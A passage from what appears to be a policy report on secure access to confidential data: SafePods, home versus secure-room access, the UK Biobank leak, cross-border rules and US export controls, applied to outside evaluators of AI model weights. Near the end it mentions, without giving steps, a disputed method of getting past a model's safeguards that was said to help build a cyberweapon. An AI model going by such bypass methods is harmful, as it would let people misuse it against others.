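| National Security Act 2023 (UK) | A person took or disclosed a trade secret without authority, for or to help a foreign power | 14 years |

In 2024, American prosecutors used the Economic Espionage Act of 1996 to charge Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, with stealing files about the company's AI computing systems. But an evaluator who published a model's weights because she thought everyone should have them could argue that the law does not cover her, since she did not act for anyone's economic benefit. A sworn census researcher who disclosed confidential data could not make that argument, because her motive does not matter. Britain has no general crime of stealing a trade secret, so if no foreign power was behind a theft,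 the company might have only a civil claim.

Computer crime law has a similar gap. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people do not break the main American hacking law merely by misusing information they had permission to obtain. An evaluator who broke into a closed part of the company's system would still violate that law, but one who misused weights they had permission to open might not.

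Government evaluators come closest to the position of a sworn researcher. US federal employees who disclose trade secrets learned through their work can lose their jobs and go to prison for up to a year, though breaking the census oath carries a much heavier sentence.

A contract can cover more than any of these laws. It can forbid carelessness as well as theft, give the company a right to audit the evaluator's computers, and require the evaluator's employer to sign. But the remedies for a breach are weak. If the weights are worth $1 billion and the evaluator works for a charity with $5 million, winning everything the charity owns would recover 0.5% of the loss. A court could order the evaluator to delete the file, but not people in other countries who already have copies.

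American trade-secret law also lets a company sue people it has no contract with, including whoever receives the stolen weights, but only if the company took reasonable measures to keep the weights secret. A developer that gave evaluators access with loose technical controls could therefore weaken its own case.

An evaluator's strongest reason to behave well may be commercial. Only a few companies build frontier models, and an evaluation group that lost the trust of one would probably lose the trust of the others. That risk deters an established group more than the threat of damages it could never pay. But like the risk to an academic's reputation, it does not deter someone who joined the group to steal the weights, and a stolen model is worth far more to a hostile government than most survey files. Penalties are therefore a weaker substitute for other controls on model weights than for other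 controls on microdata.

Evaluators' findings can also embarrass AI companies, which gives the companies a reason for secrecy that the Census Bureau mostly lacks. A broad secrecy clause could stop an evaluator from warning the public about a dangerous model. The Digital Economy Act makes exceptions for protected whistleblowing and for journalism in the public interest. American trade-secret law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to officials, but a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law. Contracts should therefore protect the weights but let evaluators disclose safety findings, except for details that would help someone misuse the model.

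AI companies could also copy the British proposal to tell accredited services which researchers have lost their accreditation. With a shared list, a ban by one company could affect a researcher's access at the others. But a company could use the list to punish a critic, so evaluators would need a right of appeal to someone outside the company. By contrast, researchers who use the UK Data Service appeal to its own director.

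## What do SafePods and other shared access points add?

Shared access points, such as Britain's SafePods, restore some of the supervision that is missing when researchers work from home, without making everyone travel to the data service's offices. Supervision matters because penalties deter people only if someone might notice a breach. The host institution, usually a university, provides the room and the staff.

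### Inside a SafePod

Most SafePods are in university libraries. Each is 2.66 metres wide, 3.33 metres deep and 2.35 metres high, according to the SafePod Network's *About A SafePod*. The door has a biometric lock, and the room contains a desk with a fixed monitor, a whiteboard, a security camera and a telephone line to a help desk. Researchers leave their belongings in a locker. The computer equipment is in a separate compartment that only a coordinator, a trained member of the university's staff, may open.

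The network's *SPN Security Services* describes a monitor that works only while the researcher, who wears a small tag, is close to it.

Most SafePods hold no confidential data. A thin client in the booth connects to the data service through a VPN, or the service can install its own terminal. The SafePod network also lets a service keep its data in the booth on an encrypted computer or hard drive. As in the early safe rooms, a thief could then carry off the data with the equipment.

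### Who runs the booths and who can use them

The Scottish Centre for Administrative Data Research manages the SafePod Network from the University of St Andrews, with ESRC funding. The network's manager, Darren Lightfoot (2023), recalls in *SafePod Network completes installation programme across the UK* that before it opened in 2021, each British safe room gave access to only one service's data. The University of Nottingham now lists seven services that researchers can reach from its SafePod, including ONS, the UK Data Service, SAIL and the Scottish Government.

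One SafePod can serve many data services because all SafePods have the same design and procedures, so a service that accredits one has accredited them all. Accreditation does not make every dataset available, because the data owner must also approve its use in SafePods, according to the UK Data Service's *More safe settings to access SecureLab* (2021).

Researchers can request a slot in any booth, regardless of their employer, once they have an approved project with one of the data services and have passed a questionnaire on the network's rules. The data service approves or declines each booking. On the day, a coordinator checks the researcher's identity and works through a list of procedures, then does the same when they leave.

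The number of SafePods has changed little since Ritchie counted 21. The SafePod Network (2026) had 22 open for booking on 26 March 2026, none of them in Wales. Another had opened at Aston University by May, according to the University of Birmingham's *May 2026 BEAR Newsletter* (2026). ADR UK's *SafePod Network* gives the total as 24, but its list includes sites at the National Archives and the University of the Highlands and Islands that were not open for booking in March. SafePods generally open from 10am to 4pm on weekdays.

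### SafePoints

Universities often struggle to find space for a metal box of this size, so the network developed the SafePoint, which turns an existing office into a secure room. The university provides a room that meets the network's physical security criteria, and the network supplies a desk with a high screen barrier, a camera and a locked cupboard for the equipment. Ritchie describes a door lock that communicates with the network's staff, who control entry. The university can use the room for other work when nobody is using it for confidential data.

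The first SafePoints opened at the London School of Economics (LSE) on 20 January 2026, according to ADR UK (2026). The LSE library has two single desks and a double desk with a partition down the middle. Two projects can use the double desk separately, or the partition can drop into the desk so that up to four people can work on one project. Teams can then look at results together, which they cannot do by video call from a SafePod.

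According to *SafePoint Information and Application Procedures* (Lightfoot, 2025), a university that opens its SafePoint to outside researchers pays roughly £6,000 for a single desk or £9,000 for a double one, plus delivery, installation, tax and any building work. The ESRC pays the rest of the desk's price and its running costs. A university can reserve a SafePoint for its own researchers if it buys one outright or includes the cost in an ESRC research grant.

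### What each scheme checks

Canada has moved from checking buildings towards checking employers and researchers. Confidential data first left Statistics Canada's offices when the agency set up research data centres at universities. The agency's *Security in the Research Data Centres (RDCs)* (2007) required walls of concrete or of drywall reinforced with wire mesh, solid doors with non-removable hinges, and grilles on windows less than three metres from the ground. Each centre needed a security audit before it received any data. These rules made sense because the data sat on a server inside the room. The agency also wanted its precautions to be visible, to reassure the people who had answered the surveys.

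Statistics Canada now uses the term "secure access points" for places including its research data centres, other secure rooms and researchers' homes. *Leveraging data for impact analysis* (Jeglic, 2024) defines an "authorized workspace" as a closed office or conference room at an organisation, or a private space at home. The Virtual Data Lab, a remote system for governments and other organisations, has replaced the secure rooms they previously needed on their own premises. The employer must get accreditation, sign an agreement and appoint a contact for Statistics Canada. Each researcher must have a security clearance, take an oath and pass a test.

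As of April 2023, a year's access for up to three people cost 13,500 Canadian dollars, whether they worked from an authorised workspace or in the supervised federal research data centre in Ottawa.

| Site | Checks on the place | Checks on who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| SafePod | Standard design; one accreditation covers all booths | Coordinators pass a background check and training |
| SafePoint | Standard desk; network approves each room | Same, under a named senior person |
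| Canadian research data centre (2007 rules) | Walls, doors, windows, locks and monitoring out of hours; audit before data arrive | A Statistics Canada employee is present during opening hours |
| Canadian authorised workspace | Must be a closed or private space | Employer is accredited and appoints a contact |

Older partner rooms have no common accreditation. LSE has two locked rooms accredited by ONS, which researchers also use for records from the Luxembourg Income Study and Eurostat, the EU's statistical office. But LSE's *Secure data access* explains that each supplier and the university's technology staff decide together whether a particular route is acceptable for that supplier's data. ONS also gives access through rooms at National Records of Scotland in Glasgow and NISRA in Belfast, according to ADR UK. The German institutes that place access points in partner institutions' rooms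 also need a separate arrangement with each partner.

### Why home access did not empty the booths

SafePods stayed in demand after home access spread. Ritchie found that some data owners still require researchers to work in a secure room and that some universities have no remote connection of their own, which partly explains the demand.

The high demand seems to be local. Lightfoot reported about 350 bookings a quarter in 2023, when the network was completing its 23rd booth. That is about 15 per booth each quarter, or slightly more than one a week. The true average was a little higher because some booths opened during the year, but a typical booth was still empty most of the time unless many bookings lasted several days.

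In London, by contrast, LSE's SafePod has been overbooked since ONS closed its safe rooms in 2021 (Boroudjou, 2025, *Transforming the Library into a Trusted Research Environment*). The closure left LSE as one of the few places in the capital where researchers could use secure data, which explains part of the demand.

Bookings would also have grown as new booths opened, regardless of home access. The network could measure how much home access reduces demand by comparing a university's bookings before and after the university signs an agreement with ONS, but neither Ritchie nor Lightfoot reports such a comparison. The steady demand is poor evidence that researchers prefer a booth, since many of the people who book one have no alternative.

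Universities could reduce this demand by arranging remote connections. That would help their researchers more than a SafePoint would, except when a dataset's owner requires a secure room.

### Is the booth worth the journey?

The clearest advantage of a SafePod is that the data service knows where the researcher is and who has arrived, which it can't confirm from a home login. A coordinator checks the person against their identification, and nobody else can walk in and read the screen. Two people can share the booth only if they work on the same project and have permission.

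The camera adds less certain protection. Data services can view the footage, which might show someone photographing the monitor. But in 2022, according to *The SafePod Network* (Grogan, 2022), each data service decided whether the camera ran during a booking. A service that leaves it off gives up much of the booth's advantage over a home, because the coordinator does not sit in the booth.

Host universities bear much of the cost. Grogan, a librarian at Nottingham, describes an installation that involved electricians, the estates department, and network security and fire safety staff. After installation, the main expense is staffing. The network had 160 coordinators in 2023, and all needed training and a background check, though each handled only about two bookings a quarter on average.

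Researchers lose time using SafePods, even though many can reach one within an hour. A two-hour round trip is long for a small correction, and they may have to wait weeks for a slot. Mike Adkins, an education researcher at Nottingham, told Grogan that having to set aside a whole morning, afternoon or day was "a small inconvenience to access critical data". But he had a booth on his own campus, and the inconvenience is greater for someone who has to travel to another city.

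The network is also too small to replace home access. If all 23 SafePods and the four places at LSE opened for six hours every weekday, with one researcher in each, they would provide 810 hours a week. That is about half an hour for each of the roughly 1,500 researchers active at ONS at any time.

Booths therefore make most sense for a small number of very sensitive datasets, and for researchers who have no other way to connect to the data. For most other work, a known location and an identity check seem to be a modest gain for the time they take.

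### Could an AI company trust someone else's room?

An AI company could use a similar booth as a terminal for outside evaluators, while the model stayed on the company's servers. As SafePod procedures already allow, the company could install its own terminal, approve each booking and have someone check the evaluator's identity. It would need to rule out local storage, because a drive in a booth at a university library could hold a complete copy of the weights.

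The people who run the site would be a bigger concern. A coordinator can open the equipment compartment, and a few minutes there might be enough to attach a device that records the screen or interferes with the connection. A background check might not catch a coordinator who works for a foreign intelligence service. The company could require two people to open the compartment, and it could use a terminal that shuts down if anyone tampers with it. Its servers could also refuse connections from any other device, as CASD's servers already do.

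A company would probably want to inspect each site as well. Accrediting one booth for all of them saves work, but any flaw in the standard design would then exist at every site, and accrediting the design doesn't check whether staff at each university follow the procedures. Canada's old rule requiring an audit of each site before data arrived is a better model, with unannounced visits afterwards.

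Evaluators would need protection from the company too. The company would own the model and control access to it, so it could refuse bookings from an evaluator whose findings it disliked, or watch the camera feed to learn what she was investigating. The contract should limit the reasons for refusing a booking. An independent operator could keep the footage and release it to the company only to investigate a suspected breach.

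## Is remote access as safe as a secure room?

No published study appears to have compared how often researchers leak confidential data from home and from a secure room. Whole datasets seem to leak very rarely from remote desktops that check everything leaving the system. Smaller leaks, such as a researcher telling a friend what was on the screen, could be common or very rare in either place.

### What Ritchie found

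The main British evidence is Ritchie's review for the Economic and Social Research Council. He interviewed secure facilities in 2022, about two years after most of them began to allow home access. None had a negative view of it or knew of a reported risk to confidentiality. Ritchie concluded that there was "no evidence for an increase in risk".

This is weaker than evidence that the risk stayed the same, which would require the numbers of breaches and researchers before and after the change, and a rough estimate of how many breaches the services missed. His review contains none of these figures. The services were also reporting on themselves, and a manager who suspected a problem might not mention it to an outside reviewer.

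Still, the interviewees would probably have been among the first to hear of a serious breach. Interviewees from several separately run services gave Ritchie the same answer, so home access is unlikely to have quickly caused obvious problems.

### Incident records and audits

Statistics Denmark had no breaches in its first four years, and the UK Data Service has said that most breaches are procedural. Neither service published separate breach rates for secure rooms and remote sessions, so these reports help little in comparing the safety of the two.

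Remote access does have a long history. According to DRAGoN, ONS let researchers across the British government's network use its remote system from 2004, fifteen years before it let academics connect through their universities. The public would probably have heard if someone had used an early remote system to steal and publish a whole national register, but probably not if a researcher had looked up a neighbour.

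Accreditation is the closest thing to an audit of ONS's service. The UK Statistics Authority's *Research Accreditation Panel minutes 28 June 2024* (2024) record that the panel re-accredited ONS after a full review and also re-accredited NISRA at the same meeting. ONS allows home access and NISRA requires a secure room, so evidently both arrangements can pass. But assessors judge whether a service has suitable controls, not how often researchers get around them. The UK Statistics Authority is also ONS's parent body, so the review was not fully independent.

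A penetration test, in which hired experts try to break into a system, would be more demanding. None of these services appears to have published one that compares secure rooms with access from home. Most such tests would also focus on outside hackers, whereas the main difference between a room and a home is what an approved researcher can do unobserved.

### How much could a clean record prove?

Suppose 1,500 researchers, about the number ONS has active at any time, worked from home for a year and none of them leaked anything. This is a hypothetical example, as ONS has not published such a record.

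If each of the 1,500 researchers has a probability *p* of leaking something in a year, the chance of no leaks is (1 − *p*)^1,500, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.2%. A year without leaks would therefore be compatible, at 95% confidence, with any rate from zero to about 0.2%, or one researcher in 500. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* researcher-years without an incident.

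A rate of 0.2% would mean three leaks a year among the 1,500 researchers. A data service might tolerate that if each leak exposed one or two people. But if 100 people had access to something whose theft nobody could reverse, the same rate would give an 18% chance (1 − 0.998^100) that at least one of them would steal it within a year, and a 63% chance within five years.

These are upper limits, and the true risk could be far lower. But to bring the limit for the whole group of 100 down to 1% a year, the service would need about 30,000 researcher-years without a leak, such as 1,500 researchers over 20 years. Even then, the limit would apply only if those 100 people behaved like survey researchers, and a more valuable target would attract more determined thieves.

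The calculation also assumes that the service detects every leak. If it detects only one in ten, a year with no detected leaks is compatible with a leak rate ten times higher.

| Share of leaks the service notices | Highest rate compatible with a clean year | Chance of at least one theft in a year among 100 people at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.2% | 18% |
| Half | 0.4% | 33% |
| One in ten | 2% | 87% |

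Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth. Logs cannot record a conversation or a photograph of the screen, so the share may be very low for the leaks that home access makes easier.

### Why a simple comparison would mislead

Even if services published their breach counts, comparing rooms with homes would be difficult because the two differ in several other ways.

Staff and cameras in a secure room catch some breaches that nobody would notice at home. Suppose ten researchers in each place break the rules, and the service catches four in the room and one at home. Judged by the breaches caught, home access would look four times as safe as the room, even though it was no safer.

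Data owners also tend to keep their most sensitive datasets in secure rooms, and an ONS service update lists a Level 0 for data that researchers may not use in a SafePod. The data people use at home are therefore, on average, less attractive to thieves. Even if breaches were equally common in both places, home access might still be riskier for any given dataset.

Researchers who work from home also differ from those who use secure rooms. In Britain they need an employer that has signed an agreement, and in the American programme they must have started a project in a laboratory first. Both rules probably select more experienced people, which again makes home access look safer.

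Home access, however, lets people log in more often and for longer, so they have more opportunities to break a rule in a year. Counting breaches per researcher would make home access look worse than counting them per hour of work.

### Two kinds of leak at UK Biobank

UK Biobank has lost data both from files that researchers downloaded and from an online platform. In June, UK Biobank (2026) published an inquiry report that covers both losses in more detail than most services provide about their breaches.

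UK Biobank opened to researchers in 2012 and let them download the data to their own systems. Over the next 12 years it supplied tens of thousands of researchers this way. It opened the online platform in 2021, mainly because whole genomes were too large to download. In mid-2024 it began requiring new projects to use the platform for everything, with a few exceptions.

The downloaded data mostly leaked by accident. Journals often ask researchers to publish the code behind their results, and some uploaded participants' data with it to GitHub, a website for sharing code. Rocher and Morley report in *UK health data research infrastructure must take privacy risk seriously* that UK Biobank had to issue at least 80 legal takedown notices. One of the files contained millions of hospital diagnoses and dates for more than 400,000 participants. medConfidential, a group that campaigns for medical privacy,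 puts the number of losses at nearly 200.

The *Guardian* investigated these leaks and identified one participant from two easily known facts. UK Biobank replies that this person had cooperated, and that it knows of nobody identified against their will. This is only modest reassurance, because someone who secretly identified a participant would have no reason to tell UK Biobank.

A remote desktop would have prevented most of these accidents, since researchers would have had no data files on their own computers to upload. UK Biobank's *Policy for use of third-party code-sharing repositories* now requires researchers to check new files with a special tool before they post code on GitHub. UK Biobank has also suspended a major US university's access because one researcher was careless. Neither step recovers copies that other people have already made.

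### How data left the platform

The records that appeared for sale in April 2026 did not come from these old downloads. UK Biobank believes the people responsible exported them from the online platform, almost two years after it had blocked most downloads there.

Researchers could get around the block. UK Biobank marked every file it supplied as non-downloadable, but the platform let researchers download files they had created themselves, because they needed to take out their results. Someone could open the participants' records, alter them, save them as a new file and download it as a "result". Nobody checked what the file contained. UK Biobank counted its review of researchers' publications as its "safe outputs" control, but that review took place after the files had been downloaded.

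The hospitals involved told UK Biobank that, in two of the three cases, the person responsible was not registered on the project and had used a registered colleague's account. One was a postgraduate researcher, whose listing offered records on all 500,000 participants, and the other was a temporary employee. The source of the third listing is still unclear. UK Biobank could not independently verify what the hospitals said.

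| | Postings on GitHub | Listings for sale |
|---|---|---|
| Where the data were | Mainly researchers' own systems, after a download | UK Biobank's online platform |
| How they leaked | Researchers posted them with their code | Someone exported altered records as results |
| Motive | None: usually an accident | Probably money |
| What would have helped most | Keeping the data on a server | An output check |

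The main failure was the lack of an output check, which would have caused the same problem in a secure room. Jefferson and Smith (2026), in *How to strengthen health data research following the UK Biobank incident*, point out that most secure environments for health data do check outputs. *Trust without safeguards*, a comment published by BMJ Group, calls UK Biobank an outlier because established services separate access to data from the release of results. The case is therefore weak evidence against services such as SecureLab, where staff examine every table.

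The borrowed accounts are more relevant to home access. A receptionist who checked identification would probably have turned the postgraduate away from a secure room, and CASD's fingerprint reader would have made it harder to use a colleague's login. An output check would have stopped both people from taking the file out, but they could still have read the records on screen.

### Found by a tip-off

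UK Biobank learned of the sale from an anonymous email on 14 April. It already employed a company to monitor the internet and the dark web, but none of its own controls had raised an alarm. The independent expert on the inquiry concluded that without the email, UK Biobank might never have known. If a reviewer had asked about the platform a month earlier, UK Biobank could truthfully have said that it had no record of anyone selling its data.

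The known leaks were also rare. UK Biobank emailed 28,582 researchers when it suspended the platform. If all of them had been active since August 2024, when it finished blocking downloads, three listings would amount to about one for every 16,000 researcher-years. The real rate is probably higher, because many of them may not have used the platform and other leaks may be undiscovered. But even a much higher rate would be well below the 0.2% in the earlier illustration.

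Leaks were rare, but one of them may have exposed the data of half a million people. UK Biobank closed the platform to everyone on 23 April and stopped analyses that were still running. In *UKB-RAP*, Collins (2026) announced that access would return in phases from September, but researchers were still waiting in the middle of that month.

By 22 October, an outside security company had confirmed that the platform met its security requirements, according to Caixin, and UK Biobank was waiting for approval from the government and the health bodies that supply its data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December update on the staged reopening.

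UK Biobank estimated that checking outputs by hand at this scale would take more than 80 full-time staff. In June, it expected to have an automated system in early 2027.

### The case against home access

Critics of home access can accept that most researchers are honest and still argue that a few people with a strong motive are enough to cause a breach, and that a service is least likely to catch them at home. UK Biobank's own monitoring missed data that was openly for sale, so a service that hears of no problems may have failed to detect them. On this view, a data owner can reasonably ask for evidence before relaxing a control, especially for records that a company or a foreign government would pay for.

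The weakness of this argument is that it applies to secure rooms as well, since nobody has shown how many breaches they prevent.

### The case for home access

Defenders of remote access can reply that the controls against copying a whole dataset are mostly the same as in a secure room. The large leaks at UK Biobank came from downloads and unchecked exports, neither of which a well-run remote desktop allows. Researchers also have a reason to protect a form of access they value. Ritchie argues that people are careful with screen sharing because they know how much their work would suffer if they lost it.

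Inconvenient security can also cause leaks. When UK Biobank moved researchers to its platform, those who worked on medical images objected that it lacked the tools they needed. UK Biobank created exemptions that let some researchers keep downloading data, and about 200 institutions now have one. Each exemption puts another copy outside UK Biobank's control. Home access makes people more willing to work on a secure server, so it may prevent more leaks than a locked room does.

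For ordinary survey data, the defenders of remote access have the stronger argument. The added risk is probably small, a typical leak would affect few people, and the burden of travelling to a secure room is certain. The critics have the stronger argument for data that someone would pay to steal, because remote access's clean record comes mostly from less tempting datasets and provides very little evidence about rare, deliberate theft.

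### What study would settle it?

Counting leaks is too slow a way to compare the safety of remote access and secure rooms. Suppose one researcher in 1,000 leaks something each year in a secure room and two in 1,000 do so at home. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, a study would need about 23,500 researcher-years in each group. With 1,500 researchers split evenly between the two groups, the study would take 31 years, even if the service noticed every leak.

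A better study would measure things that happen more often. A service could take projects that already qualify for home access and randomly assign half of them to a secure room for six months. Both groups would then use equally sensitive data and have similarly experienced researchers.

The service could then test how well it detects breaches in the room and at home. It would ask some accredited researchers, without warning the staff who monitor sessions, to break the rules, for example by photographing a page of invented records or letting a colleague use their login. If staff noticed 30 of 50 attempts in the room and 2 of 50 at home, data owners would at last have a measure of how much supervision in the room improves detection.

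An anonymous survey could estimate how often ordinary researchers break the rules. Each person would privately toss a coin and answer "yes" if it landed heads, or truthfully if it landed tails. No single answer would incriminate anyone, but if 55% of the group said yes, about 10% had probably broken the rule. With 750 people in each group, the survey could reliably detect a gap of about 15 percentage points. That is precise enough to study common habits, such as working where a partner can see the screen, but not to study theft.

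Services could also make leaks easier to trace by adding a different invented person to each project's data. UK Biobank's analysts used the sellers' screenshots to link two of the listings to particular projects, which shows how useful such marks can be once a leak is discovered.

None of these methods would reveal much about spies, who are too rare to sample and would lie in the survey. The staged breaches would reveal the most, if the people attempting them were skilled and had plenty of time to prepare.

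## Can a researcher in another country log in?

A researcher in another country usually can't log in without a special arrangement, even though the records would stay on the same server. The obstacles are mostly legal, because a remote desktop can send its picture abroad as easily as within the country. To get around them, several data services have gone back to using secure rooms in each other's buildings.

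### Why location matters when the data stay put

Penalties are hard to enforce abroad. If a Brazilian-born economist in São Paulo told a company what she saw in a British wage survey, British prosecutors probably couldn't bring her to court, because Brazil's constitution forbids extraditing native-born citizens. Losing British research council grants would hardly affect her university either. The data service could still ban her, but it might have no other penalty to use.

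Looking at a record from abroad can also count as sending it there. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation that transfers personal data outside the European Economic Area needs legal grounds, such as an official finding that the other country protects data adequately or a contract with standard clauses. In guidance from 2023, the European Data Protection Board treats remote access as a transfer when a separate organisation in the other country can see the data. A German data service that let an Indian university view personal data remotely would therefore be making a transfer. An employee who logs in to her own company's system during a business trip to India does not trigger these rules, because she is still part of the company.

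A foreign state may also force the researcher to cooperate. China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, for example, requires citizens and organisations to support intelligence work. A remote desktop leaves no files on the laptop for the police to seize, but they could order the researcher to log in while they watched. The EU's highest court had similar worries about the United States, and in 2020 it struck down an agreement on data transfers there because American surveillance law gave Europeans too little protection.

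These reasons are stronger for some countries than for others. A British service has little cause to fear that Norway will force a researcher to log in, so this argument doesn't justify a ban on all foreign access.

### Rules on where researchers are and where they have lived

The UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) forbids access to its research service from outside the UK "in all circumstances". The rule depends on where researchers are, not on their nationality, so a French economist who lives in Manchester can log in from home if her project and employer qualify. The ban also covers short trips. A British professor at a two-day conference in Paris cannot log in, even to correct a table.

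The American Federal Statistical Research Data Centers require researchers to have lived in the US for at least three of the last five years. A doctoral student who arrived from India in September 2023 could meet this condition by September 2026, while an American who had spent the last three years in London could not. The rule probably exists because investigators find it hard to check someone's background abroad.

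Researchers at the centers must also report any change of citizenship or visa. Before changing visa type, they should ask whether they would keep their sworn status, because losing it could interrupt their research.

Denmark adopted remote access early, but Statistics Denmark long authorised only Danish research institutions. Foreign researchers could use its records through an affiliation with one of them, which left a Danish institution responsible. The office could suspend that institution if something went wrong. Denmark has also worked with Finland, Norway and Sweden on Tryggve, a shared platform for sensitive data. Bishop and colleagues welcomed such projects in 2022, but found that most established remote services still limited which data they offered or where researchers could be.

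Under a 2013 regulation, Eurostat can send partly anonymised "scientific-use files" to research organisations it recognises. Researchers can use its more detailed "secure-use files" only in its own access facilities or in others it has accredited.

### A safe room for another country's data

The International Data Access Network (IDAN) lets researchers use foreign data without travelling to the country that holds them. Its members, which include France's CASD, put access points to their data in each other's secure rooms. For example, CASD reports that researchers can use some of the UK Data Service's survey data from the secure room of Germany's Institute for Employment Research in Nuremberg.

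Under this kind of arrangement, a researcher in Germany who wants British data goes through these steps:

1. She applies to the British service, which judges her project by its own rules.
2. She signs the British service's user agreement, and her employer signs it too.
3. She visits the German room, where local staff are in charge.
4. She logs in from a terminal connected to the server in Britain. The files stay there.
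5. The British service checks her results before releasing them.

The screen image still crosses a border, so using a secure room does not exempt the service from the rules on data transfers. But the service knows where the researcher is and has an agreement with the institution that runs the room. That institution can turn people away, and it could lose its own access to foreign data if something goes wrong. If the researcher connected from her flat in Nuremberg, the encryption could be just as good, but nobody in Germany would be supervising her on the service's behalf.

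For researchers in another country, the secure room mainly solves a legal problem. Bishop and colleagues expected networks of secure rooms to remain essential for the foreseeable future, although they preferred that researchers have access from their own desks. They also thought setting up a room was often a useful step towards desktop access, since both require most of the same contracts and procedures.

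### The GESIS pilot

The link between GESIS in Cologne and the UK Data Service shows how much work one such connection takes. It was part of an EU project meant to free researchers from travelling, which began in January 2019 and ran for 40 months. The pandemic closed the rooms the project depended on, which stalled it for two years and delayed the researchers' tests until 1 April 2022, in the project's last month.

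Wiltshire and colleagues describe the tests, which followed two technical trials in January and February. Silvia Avram of the University of Essex used the UK Data Service's room to study wages in the German General Social Survey, including sensitive regional data. Simon Parker of the German Cancer Research Centre used the GESIS room to study whether reluctance to be vaccinated varied by region. He worked with three British studies that follow people from birth.

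Both researchers logged in, ran some analyses and submitted results for checking. Their problems were mostly small:

- GESIS's room had an American-style keyboard, but the system expected a European one, so Parker could not type a backslash without changing the settings.
- Some files that Parker had asked the UK Data Service to import were missing when he started.
- Avram received her login details in an encrypted container, which she thought less technical researchers might struggle to open.
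- Avram also found that GESIS took very long to release results.

The administrative problems could be harder to fix. Parker was already an accredited researcher in Britain, but the UK Data Service had trouble confirming this with ONS. New users of SecureLab data at GESIS would normally have a short in-person training session, but Parker pointed out that the services had not decided who would give it or when.

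The pilot is good evidence that the technology works, but weaker evidence that ordinary researchers could use it. Avram and Parker each had years of experience with secure data, and support staff from both organisations were available throughout. When the tests ended, both rooms were still closed to regular visitors.

### New laws on health and other sensitive data

The European Health Data Space, an EU regulation that came into force in March 2025, may make such bilateral arrangements less necessary for health records. Most of its rules on research will apply from March 2029. A researcher in Spain will then be able to apply for a permit to use Finnish hospital records, but she will have to work in a secure research environment and download only anonymous results.

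Countries outside the EU can join the network if they give EU researchers access on equivalent terms. Inside the EU, common rules could make the room in Nuremberg less necessary, because the Finnish authorities would not need a separate agreement with a Spanish institution. But national differences have slowed cross-border access even under the GDPR, which was also meant to be a common law.

In the United States, a Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 limits access to Americans' sensitive data for people and organisations linked to six "countries of concern", including China and Russia. The rule applies to large collections, such as health data on more than 10,000 people or human genomes from more than 100, even if they no longer include names.

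The rule's definition of access includes viewing data through a cloud service, so it can apply even if the files stay on an American server. The rule mainly covers commercial dealings, such as selling or licensing data, and exempts research funded by the US government, so an unpaid academic collaboration may fall outside it. But in the same month, the National Institutes of Health, the main American funder of medical research, separately barred institutions in these countries from its controlled data repositories.

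### Are model weights under export control?

American export law raises a similar question about whether a company has exported anything when someone abroad uses its AI model running on an American server. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main rules, which cover technology as well as goods.

Location matters less under these rules than it does at ONS. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the US, the law treats this as an export to that person's home country, known as a "deemed export". This rule does not apply to lawful permanent residents.

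In January 2025, BIS issued a rule to control the unpublished weights of some advanced models. The rule applied to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, according to *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's summary. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights to any country unless an exception applied. BIS would normally have refused licences, except for exports to certain allies such as Australia, Canada and Denmark.

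The Trump administration rescinded this rule in May 2025, and no general control on weights appears to have replaced it, so a company can probably let a British researcher work on its weights without an export licence. But BIS can still impose a licence requirement on an individual company immediately, by sending it a letter without public notice.

### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic received such a letter on 12 June 2026. It concerned Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable was open to the public, while Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available to fewer users. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered all foreign nationals inside and outside the US, including those who worked for Anthropic.

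Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 for everyone because it could not reliably sort its users by nationality, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the case the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

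The dispute was about a way to get around Fable's safeguards. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the method could make a cyberweapon work. Anthropic replied that the demonstration it had reviewed revealed only a few minor, already known software weaknesses, which other public models could also find.

The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review, as Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The government's new caution also affected OpenAI, which had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers, according to Nolan (2026) in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*.

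### Does remote use count as an export?

A researcher in another country who only sends questions to a model and reads the answers is probably not receiving an export under the existing rules. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that a deemed export requires a "release" of technology. BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily one. A Fable user never sees the model's weights or source code. BIS has also treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

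The government's best reply is that people can copy a model's abilities by distillation, which means asking the model an enormous number of questions and training another model on its answers. Anthropic has accused foreign laboratories of doing this.

But the export rules do not count giving a finished program to a foreigner in the US as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer could, with enough work, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should make every chat with a model an export.

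Rozenshtein also raises the possibility that some answers, such as instructions for building a cyberweapon, could themselves be controlled technology. That would be a better justification for blocking those answers than for blocking every foreign user. He also notes that the House of Representatives passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law does not clearly cover it. A company challenged the June order in court on 23 June, but the government withdrew the order a week later, so the case may never produce a ruling.

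The answer could be different for researchers with deeper access. Someone who can open the weights file has probably received the technology, even if the file never leaves the company's server. Access to gradients and activations falls somewhere in between, since a researcher can study them without seeing the weights. A company could reduce the legal risk of giving foreign researchers white-box access by letting them run experiments through an interface that never displays the weights.

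In November, BIS (2026) began to control one kind of remote access directly, with a rule on the use of advanced AI chips through data centres in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), data centres now need a licence for the chips if they provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. Because this part of the rule targets the supply of computing power, it would not normally affect a British evaluator who logs in to a model in California.

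### Why a room does not solve the nationality problem

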